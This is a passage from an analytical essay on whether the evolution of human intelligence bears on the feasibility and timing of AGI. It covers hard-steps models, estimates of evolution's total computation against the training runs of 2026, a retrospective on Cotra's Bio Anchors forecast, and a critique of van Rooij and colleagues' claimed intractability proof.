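The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need more than half of today's level, and open fires need about 88 percent of it. Humans could therefore have lived here reliably for only the last 9 percent or so of the Earth's history. On this view, we arrived fairly soon after the planet became suitable rather than late.

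Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps were as improbable as they look. That each happened only once is the main reason for thinking so, but there are other ways for an event to look unique:

- Other instances may have died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own machinery for photosynthesis roughly 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. It has only three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.
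- The first success may prevent later ones. Once bacteria that release oxygen were everywhere, a beginner at the same trade would have had little chance of competing.
- A success may destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and then filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

Carter had already replied that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have been the result of a hard step. In that case, oxygen doesn't explain the delay without appealing to luck. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have needed only time. Estimates of how much time range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. But Mills and colleagues accept that the rise could have needed unlikely geology, and they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

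Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the oxygen explanation in their model. They allowed the last two steps to happen only after oxygen had risen and, for intelligence, after vertebrates had reached land. Fast steps became much more plausible, but the probability that intelligence had less than a 1 in 10¹² chance of evolving was still over 60 percent. This result again depends heavily on the range of waiting times they started with.

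The oxygen explanation also leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained, because we can still ask why the atmosphere took about as long to change as the Sun lasts, rather than a tenth of the time or ten times as long. Mills and colleagues say nobody knows whether the Earth was fast, slow or typical in this respect. We may eventually find out with telescopes. If most old, Earth-like planets have oxygen in their atmospheres, then oxygen isn't the bottleneck and photosynthesis probably isn't a hard step.

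Mills and colleagues have, I think it is fair to say, removed much of the support for Carter's conclusion without establishing the opposite one.

### What this means for AGI

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument for AI. They reason that the self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. They find mixed and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), mainly from convergent evolution and the small number of recent hard steps.

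Their conclusion about recent hard steps holds up well, even if Mills and colleagues are right. Suppose the Earth became suitable for humans 400 million years ago and will stay so for another 1.1 billion years. We then appeared 27 percent of the way through the available time (0.4 of 1.5 billion years). The chance of finishing that early is 27 percent with one hard step, 7 percent with two and 2 percent with three. So there were probably no more than one or two hard steps between early fish and humans, and possibly none.

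But a single very improbable step would be enough to make human-level intelligence rare. If the step from an ape's mind to a human's had odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, we would see the same fossil record, the same clever crows and the same lack of any second technological species. Shulman and Bostrom also mention a kind of bad luck that wouldn't show up in the model. Perhaps most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, and the animals that have it keep a better type from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the planets where this didn't happen, it would evolve on an ordinary schedule.

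The claim that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument is therefore correct but modest. Someone who accepts SIA can keep the argument almost intact, but must also accept some strange beliefs about the universe. Those who reject it can use the evidence to rule out many ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but not the one that matters most for AGI.

The selection effect doesn't weaken the possibility claim, because a single human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, however much luck its evolution took. It does weaken the reachability claim, because it removes one reason to think that designs for general intelligence are easy to find. But rarity in the universe is still a poor measure of difficulty for engineers. They don't have to start from single cells, and three of the four steps that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider came before there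 were any brains.

Luck would matter much more to someone who hoped to produce AGI by rerunning evolution on a computer. One attempt would take as much computation as animal brains have done since the first nervous systems. If only one planet in a million gets from nervous systems to human-level intelligence, that person should expect to need about a million attempts.

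## How AI research differs from natural selection, and what evolution's search would cost

AI companies write learning programs, train them on data and keep the versions that work, rather than rerunning evolution. How much we can learn from the history of life about their chances of building AGI depends on how closely this work resembles natural selection, and on whether they will have to repeat any of evolution's long search.

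### An outer search and an inner learner

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer one. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm is the player, which takes in the screen and chooses moves. The outer algorithm is the training procedure, which repeatedly edits the player to improve its score. In human evolution, the inner algorithm is the brain and the outer algorithm is natural selection, which edits the brain through the genes.

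It is tempting to carry this comparison all the way to AGI. Engineers would run a large enough outer search, and a general intelligence would come out of it, as one came out of evolution. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, because it requires three things to be true together:

- An automated outer search finds the inner algorithm.
- The outer search does most of the design work, so the engineers don't understand how the result operates.
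- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and doesn't need the outer search while it is thinking. (People don't have to produce several generations of descendants before they can answer a hard question.)

He prefers a different comparison, in which the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning during a person's life to training, the adult mind to the trained system, and evolution to the engineers.

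The two comparisons imply very different amounts of work. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections, so evolution can't have encoded much knowledge in the brain directly. It produced a learner that acquires nearly all of its knowledge after birth. If engineers have to find such a learner by automated search, their task is something like evolution's, but if they can write one themselves, they only have to give it the equivalent of an upbringing.

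### Will people write the learner themselves?

Byrnes expects researchers to design AGI's learning algorithms themselves, partly because engineers have always worked this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't build thousands of glider variants and keep the best. People also wrote the standard learning algorithms. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, combined many learning techniques, and automated search chose at most the values of a few settings.

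He also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognizes trucks in photographs meets both conditions, since it runs thousands of times a second and must contain what trucks look like from every angle. Learning algorithms don't meet either condition, because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and depend on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before will probably turn up again.

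Testing candidates is also slow. Each learner needs time to learn before the outer search can evaluate it, and a human needs years to build up common sense. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months. A search that gets one result every few months can adjust some settings, but it can't invent a learning algorithm from nothing. The programmers would look at the results and start fixing the problems themselves long before the search succeeded.

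Byrnes's last argument is that a learner found by search may run inefficiently. Training can only build an inner algorithm out of operations the network already performs, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. If a good learner has to sort a list, the search may assemble a clumsy sorting method out of multiplications, although the chip could sort the list directly. Byrnes thinks a learner that people wrote and understood might run orders of magnitude faster.

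The best reply is that the outer search could produce a learner that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning. Byrnes says this possibility is probably the weakest point in his case. Language models fit the description at least partly. They gain knowledge in training, but they can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, using a procedure that no engineer wrote.

Byrnes, writing when GPT-3 was the leading language model, doubted that this would go far enough. A model that already knows what is in a biology textbook gains nothing in training from being able to learn it. Developers would also have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once in the training procedure they write and again in the learner that training discovers. He thought they would more likely keep the training procedure running while people use the system, so the system keeps learning.

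I find the first of these doubts weaker than the second. During training, a language model constantly processes new documents, and it predicts their later pages better if it learns from the earlier ones. Ordinary training therefore rewards learning, at least within a single document. It is much less clear whether it rewards learning that accumulates over months.

People designed the network and training procedure of today's systems, and training produced nearly everything else. Even if Byrnes is wrong and training does discover the crucial learning algorithm, it starts from a large network that people designed, while evolution started from a few connected cells.

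### Five differences, and whom they favor

Natural selection is wasteful because it lacks foresight. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers, and that it can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. Engineers routinely make such predictions. Even the automated part of their work uses information that natural selection lacks. In gradient descent, the usual training procedure, the computer calculates which way to change each adjustable number in the network to reduce the error, then changes them all slightly at once. Foresight makes AGI easier to reach, but it helps least with problems nobody understands, and nobody yet has a full theory of general intelligence.

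The ability to copy what a system has learned may be a bigger advantage. Most animals pass on their genes, but what they learned is lost when they die. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, for each single step of natural selection. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

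AI developers didn't have to wait for culture to appear. They can copy a trained model exactly, and they train new ones on text that records what people have learned over thousands of years. This makes AGI much easier to reach than human intelligence was. Pope infers that we shouldn't expect AI to make a sudden leap like the one humans made, because AI development has no comparable waste left to eliminate. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replies that AI systems could do research on AI or seek out their own training data, much as people worked out how to teach their children. Pope accepts that both could speed up progress but expects a smaller jump. AI development already has an advantage over evolution, whoever is right about how much more it can gain in this way.

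Speed is a more mixed advantage. Researchers can try an idea on a small network in hours, while a human generation takes decades. But evolution tested enormous numbers of animals at the same time, and large AI experiments are scarce. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center could complete a little over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and expected a newer site, Colossus 2, to more than double that number by the end of 2026. Developers partly get around this scarcity by experimenting on small models. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Fast iteration therefore makes AGI easier to reach if researchers can predict from small experiments what large systems will do, but if the decisive abilities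 appear only at full scale, engineers get far fewer trials than evolution had.

Evolution was also selecting for reproduction, not intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of selection's effect goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Animals that usually die young have little time to benefit from learning. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that a social animal can sometimes do better by being likeable and relying on clever companions than by being clever itself.

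Engineers can reward problem-solving directly, which makes AGI easier to reach, but they have to decide what to measure. Animals had to survive and reproduce in the varied conditions of the real world, and nobody had to design that test. A network can do well on a narrower test without becoming generally intelligent, so I think rewarding problem-solving directly is a smaller advantage than it first appears.

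Biology also limits how good a brain can be. A larger brain needs more food, produces more heat, and makes it harder for a baby's head to fit through its mother's pelvis. Smaller neurons would allow a denser brain, but according to *There are no free lunches*, neurons in the human cortex are already near the size at which random openings of the channels in their membranes would set off false signals. Signals also travel slowly along nerve fibers, so a much bigger brain would take longer to coordinate its parts. A data center has none of these problems, although it uses vastly more power than a brain. Overall, this makes AGI easier to reach.

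The genome's small size may have helped evolution, however. The genome can't hold much knowledge, so selection had to improve the brain by making it better at learning rather than by filling it with facts. Byrnes points out that an AI system with room for terabytes of information is under no such pressure, because it can do well in training by storing the answers.

### How much computation evolution did

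Most of the five differences favor engineers, but they don't tell us by how much. One way to get a number is to estimate the computation in evolution's search and ask how much of it engineers can avoid. The basic formula is

neurons alive at any time × FLOP per second per neuron × seconds,

where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Shulman and Bostrom begin their estimate of animal neurons with the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming all the people in the world had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

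Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The computation needed to simulate each neuron is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much of the neuron's detail a simulation has to include. The totals below are calculated from Shulman and Bostrom's figures.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP per second per neuron | Total FLOP over a billion years |
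|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, in outline | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to get through the whole billion years of evolution in one year. Over the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, that comes to a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The lower figure of 10³¹ seems to be a mistake, because the least computationally demanding neuron models they list lead to 10³⁴ FLOP per second, a thousand times more.

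The best-known estimate is Ajeya Cotra's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Cotra in 2020 to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Her report is about "transformative" AI, which is not quite the same as AGI and means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such AI with several biological quantities, including the total computation over the course of evolution.

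Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra reasoned that our average ancestor was tiny and did about as much computation as a nematode, a microscopic worm, which she put at 10⁴ FLOP per second. She assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and rounded the period to 10¹⁶ seconds:

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

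This is just below the smallest estimate in the table. Cotra counted worms while Shulman and Bostrom counted insects, so the agreement is partly luck. Her worms do 10²⁵ FLOP per second altogether, the same as 10²⁵ neurons at one FLOP per second each. If intelligence depends on the realistic electrical behavior of single neurons, the computation required is more than a million times greater. So 10⁴¹ FLOP is better read as a low estimate of the computation done by animal nervous systems than as a middle one.

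Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated the total from energy instead of neurons. They converted the energy the Earth gets from the Sun into computation, using the efficiency of either a human brain or a whole human body. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. Ege Erdil started from the least energy that physics allows a computation to use and arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. To get there, he reduced his first answer by about 11 orders of magnitude, using rough guesses for various inefficiencies.

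### How that compares with the training runs of 2026

The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if growth has continued at that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 use roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an extrapolation, because companies don't always disclose such figures, but Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and shows that growth is still exponential.

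Cotra estimates that the world's animals did 10²⁵ FLOP every second. By this estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution, and a run ten times larger would match a little over eight minutes.

The remaining gap to 10⁴¹ FLOP is a factor of about 20 trillion. At fivefold growth a year, companies would close it in 19 years, but they can't sustain that growth merely by building more data centers. Current chips do about 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 25,000 years. Even if Cotra's low estimate is right, repeating evolution's computation would require far more efficient chips.

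If engineers can write the learner themselves, they need far less computation than evolution's search would take. Joe Carlsmith's best guess, in a report published by Coefficient Giving, is that running one plausible kind of brain model takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain of that kind does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and age 30. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much, so computing power is already ample if people can write a learner as good as a newborn's brain. Searching for one exactly as evolution did would take about 17 orders of magnitude more computation than the brain does in those 30 years, which is far out of reach.

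### What the estimates leave out

A simulation of evolution would have to include the animals' environment as well as their neurons. Sempere suggests the video game *Minecraft* and present-day simulations of the atmosphere as rough guides to how much computation the environment would take. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for either one throughout evolution would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹.

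That estimate seems too low to me, because a single copy of *Minecraft* has no room for 10²¹ worms. If every animal needed its own copy, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the environment would take far more compute than the brains. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for simulating living things and their surroundings molecule by molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that this would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, even allowing just one FLOP per second for each atom.

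Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. An artificial world would probably be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature, perhaps one that rewards abstract reasoning and leaves out weather, parasites and digestion. AI programs already learn in very simple settings, such as games and theorem-proving. An engineer might also be able to test an animal's abilities without simulating every second of its life. I think they are right that a simulation can leave out molecular detail, but nobody has shown how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence.

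The estimates also assume that Earth's luck was average. Erdil thinks that allowing for unusual luck could multiply the compute required by up to a million, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. But he argues that no correction is necessary if the abilities that matter all evolved within the last ten million years, because hard steps should be much more than ten million years apart.

Both of these objections raise the estimate of the computation needed, but a third could lower it by far more, because engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search. They can skip the lethal mutations, use smaller populations, and give every candidate a clear test instead of waiting to see which ones happen to survive. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, still hundreds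 of millions of times more than the largest training runs. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which an ordinary laptop could do in a few hours. We can't tell from such a wide range whether artificial evolution is practical.

The estimate of evolution's total computation is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what AGI would require, because it leaves out the environment and possibly a lot of luck. It also doesn't predict how much computation AGI will take, since nobody plans to search so wastefully. The existence of human brains already supports the claim that AGI can be reached, and the estimate adds little to that support.

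### Yudkowsky's criticism, and how the forecast turned out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought Cotra should have discarded the biological comparisons. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarize his view, AI advances through new kinds of algorithms, and the amount of computation one kind needs is little help in predicting how much the next will need. Nobody could have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3 by running it on a bigger computer. The amount of computation evolution used is even less help, because engineers won't develop intelligence the way evolution did.

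Carl Shulman, who wrote the earlier estimate with Bostrom, replied that progress in AI software has mostly depended on hardware. He argued that researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after computers become powerful enough to run them, so a forecast based on computing power can work even though the algorithms keep changing. This is a reasonable defense of counting FLOP, but it doesn't show that evolution's total is the right benchmark.

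Cotra didn't rely on it heavily. She gave the evolutionary comparison a weight of 10 percent, and her other comparisons included the computation in a human lifetime and the cost of training a network about as powerful as a brain. Together they pointed to the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from early 2026, judges that date about 20 years too late. (The post gives the evolutionary figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's was 10⁴¹.)

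The post finds that Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. They became about 200 percent more efficient, so each year developers needed a third as much computation as the year before to get the same result. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, she forecast that the effective computation available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600.

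Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her figure came mostly from a study of how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where more remains to be discovered. When John Crox put updated figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

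Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He expected a fundamentally new approach that would make the calculations irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten reports no sign of one by early 2026. But he also argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. The first reason now looks right.

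The look back provides little evidence about the evolutionary estimate, because the model's dates barely change if one removes every comparison except a network as powerful as a brain that can handle tasks lasting hours to days. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a different problem, raised by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had assumed that the AI methods of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they couldn't show how good the algorithms of 2020 were. The forecast depended most on how quickly people would improve those algorithms, which she couldn't have learned by counting neurons or worms.

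## The claimed proof that human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data

Faster chips and better algorithms help only if some algorithm can solve the problem in a feasible amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behavior from data. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computer, which would make human-like AI possible in principle, but they dispute that this makes it feasible. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

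The paper concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. It also circulated under a milder headline, for example in mpweiher's forum thread *AGI is far from inevitable*, which drew 257 comments. If the proof covers human behavior, the current-methods claim is false, and so is any version of the reachability claim that relies on machine learning.

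### The problem in the proof

In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia tries to build AGI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many error-free samples of human behavior as time allows and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each sample pairs a situation with something a human might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s.

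| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The distribution that the samples come from |
| s | A situation |
| n | The length of a situation in bits |
| b | A behavior |
| B | The set of all possible behaviors, each m bits long |
| Bₛ | The behaviors that a human might show in situation s |
| A | The algorithm that Dr. Ingenia is looking for, which turns a situation into a behavior A(s) |
| L_A | The program that describes A |
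| K | The greatest length that L_A may have |
| δ(n) | The chance with which the learning method must succeed |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat random guessing |

Given K and a way of sampling from D, the task is to find a program L_A no longer than K whose algorithm A satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something acceptable in a random situation. The fraction is the number of acceptable behaviors divided by the number of possible ones, which is how often a random guess would be acceptable. The learning method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as each stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d once n is large.

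Suppose situations are 100 bits long and behaviors are 10 bits long. If 256 of the 1,024 possible behaviors are acceptable, a random guess succeeds 25 percent of the time. With a margin of 1/n², A has to succeed 25.01 percent of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², the learning method needs to find such an algorithm in only one attempt out of 10,000. These requirements are deliberately weak, because if even they are infeasible to meet, then so is a close imitation of a human.

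### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. This is called polynomial time. A problem is intractable if no such algorithm exists for it.

*The subset parity learning problem* describes a game that shows why this matters. In a version with switches, one player secretly chooses some of n switches, and the other has to work out which ones. The second player sees many random settings of all the switches and learns, for each setting, whether the number of chosen switches that are on is odd or even. There are 2ⁿ possible choices, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all.

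| Switches (n) | Possible choices (2ⁿ) | Time to try them all, at a billion per second | Time for n³ steps, at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 13 days | about a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | a thousandth of a second |

A computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time if it tries every choice.

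This game is tractable because it has a shortcut. Each setting gives the player an equation, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the answer in roughly n³ steps. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem has no such shortcut.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who had a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem could also quickly solve another problem, which complexity theorists already believe to be intractable. The authors call this other problem Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

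- Perfect: some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n, this is barely better than tossing a coin.

The task is to decide which case holds. The reduction goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's problem exists.
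2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat x as the situation and y as the human behavior, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviors and one is acceptable, so random guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run the learning method many times, and test every program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50 percent, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

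In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run has at least a small chance of finding one. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 50,000 runs all fail is below 1 percent. In the chance case, the method may produce anything, but no program that short can do noticeably better than a coin flip. The procedure nearly always gives the right answer, and it takes only polynomial time. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, Dr. Ingenia's problem is too. This result is the paper's Ingenia Theorem.

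*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices, the theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even one that can toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. This assumption implies the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly without tossing coins. Most experts believe both, but P ≠ NP was still unproved in June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discussed whether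 AI would change that. The Ingenia Theorem is therefore conditional, though this is not its main weakness.

### Human behavior or any data at all

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap between the theorem and the conclusion about AGI. When the paper he criticizes introduces Dr. Ingenia's problem, the distribution D describes human behavior. In the second step of the reduction, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which may look nothing like human behavior. That paper's appendix explicitly requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution".

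The proof therefore rules out a fast method that can learn from every possible D, but not one that can learn from the particular D that describes humans. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves only two variables. So a particular SAT problem isn't necessarily hard just because SAT as a whole is.

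Human behavior has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For instance, people playing chess mostly make legal moves. The proof never mentions any feature of human behavior, so one could replace "human behavior" throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The same reasoning would then show that computers can't feasibly learn to label those photographs, which they have done well since 2012, or to tell bright images from dark ones.

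Labeling photographs is a narrow task, while human cognition is open-ended, but the proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't use this difference. They also apply their conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, so they can't dismiss image recognition as irrelevant.

Their low bar causes another problem. The theorem only requires a system to beat random guessing by a small margin, and they write that existing AI systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". But a language model that has processed a page of 3,000 characters, or about 24,000 bits, can predict the next word a person wrote far better than chance. If the work of training a model doubled with every extra bit of input, nobody could have trained one.

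The authors answer that AI systems seem human-like only in lenient tests, and that rigorous tests reveal large differences. They call such systems "decoys". Many AI systems have indeed failed rigorous tests of human-likeness, but those tests set a much higher standard than the theorem does, so the failures don't confirm the theorem.

### Can the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy reports that Iris van Rooij, the paper's first author, defends the proof on the grounds that it allows only data that a fast program could generate, not completely arbitrary data. Human behavior is presumably of this kind if the brain is a computer, but so are many other kinds of data. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles a message in a way that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A fast program can generate scrambled data that no fast method can learn to predict, but nobody has shown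 that human behavior is like this.

A better defense is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behavior may include the hard cases. For example, someone could encrypt messages by hand, and no learning method could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't an interesting failure, because other people couldn't predict the result either, and an AGI has to be able to encrypt a message, not guess someone else's key. If the data include the person's intermediate steps or code for the algorithm, the learning problem may become much easier.

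Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. The choice of method can matter a lot. In the game with the switches, gradient descent does very badly, while Gaussian elimination solves it easily. Guerzhoy says that nobody has ruled out a method with the right bias for human behavior, but doesn't claim to know that one exists.

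According to the paper, engineers can't avoid the theorem by building a mind one ability at a time. If they could feasibly train systems to learn each ability from data and then combine them, they could feasibly produce the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. This argument is valid only if the theorem applies to human cognition, which is the point in dispute.

### The limit on the program's length

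Another weakness comes from K, the maximum length of the program. In Hirahara's hard problems, the perfect program computes the same kind of rule as in the game with the switches, and Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program can express that rule. For example, listing which of 1,000 switches the first player chose takes 1,000 bits, but if the player chose every third switch, a very short program is enough.

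So if Dr. Ingenia had room for the full list, these problems would be easy. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the memory available for the program and acknowledge that Dr. Ingenia can buy more. AI companies can train a network much larger than necessary, since they don't need the shortest program that behaves like a human, or anything close to it.

This limit would be hard to remove under the same assumption. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to show that learning is NP-hard even when the learner may produce a longer program than necessary. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) reports that the connection "remains elusive" and that some of the standard approaches face formal barriers. Assuming instead that secure cryptography exists would make some data unlearnable for any fast method, whatever the length of the program. Secure cryptography probably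 does exist, but this is a stronger assumption than the one in the proof, and it still wouldn't show whether human behavior is among the unlearnable data.

Even a proof about human behavior might not tell us much about real systems. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that results in complexity theory mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of real-world complexity would require an astronomical amount of time or data. But the situations people deal with are limited in size, and NP-hardness does not establish the size at which a problem becomes infeasible.

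### Evolution as a counterexample

If producing a human-like mind is infeasible, it is puzzling that evolution produced one. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that someone who thinks the mind is physical and that no physical process can feasibly produce one must believe either that P = NP, so that problems which look intractable are not, or that human minds arose by an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds the first option easier to accept. It is simpler to give up the claim that producing a human-like mind is intractable.

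The paper partly answers this. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish running a mind from finding one, and their theorem holds even if every program that Dr. Ingenia considers runs quickly. A brain can therefore work efficiently even if the search for its design was infeasible. This explains how people can think, but not how evolution found the design.

A problem that exponential growth makes hopeless for AI companies would have been practically hopeless for evolution too. The paper's defenders could point out that its conclusion is about systems built within a few decades and that evolution had far more time, but extra time hardly helps when the work grows exponentially. By Cotra's estimate, evolution did about 20 trillion times as much computation as the largest training runs of 2026. If the work doubled with every bit, as it does when someone tries every choice of switches, that much extra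 computation would be enough for only 44 more bits, or less than six characters of text. Even the highest estimate based on Shulman and Bostrom's figures would allow only about 80 more bits.

A much better answer is that evolution never faced Dr. Ingenia's problem, which is to match human behavior given samples of it. Evolution produced animals that survived, and the behavior of one of those species is what we now call human. This didn't require a method that can learn from whatever data it is given, so evolution is not a counterexample to the theorem.

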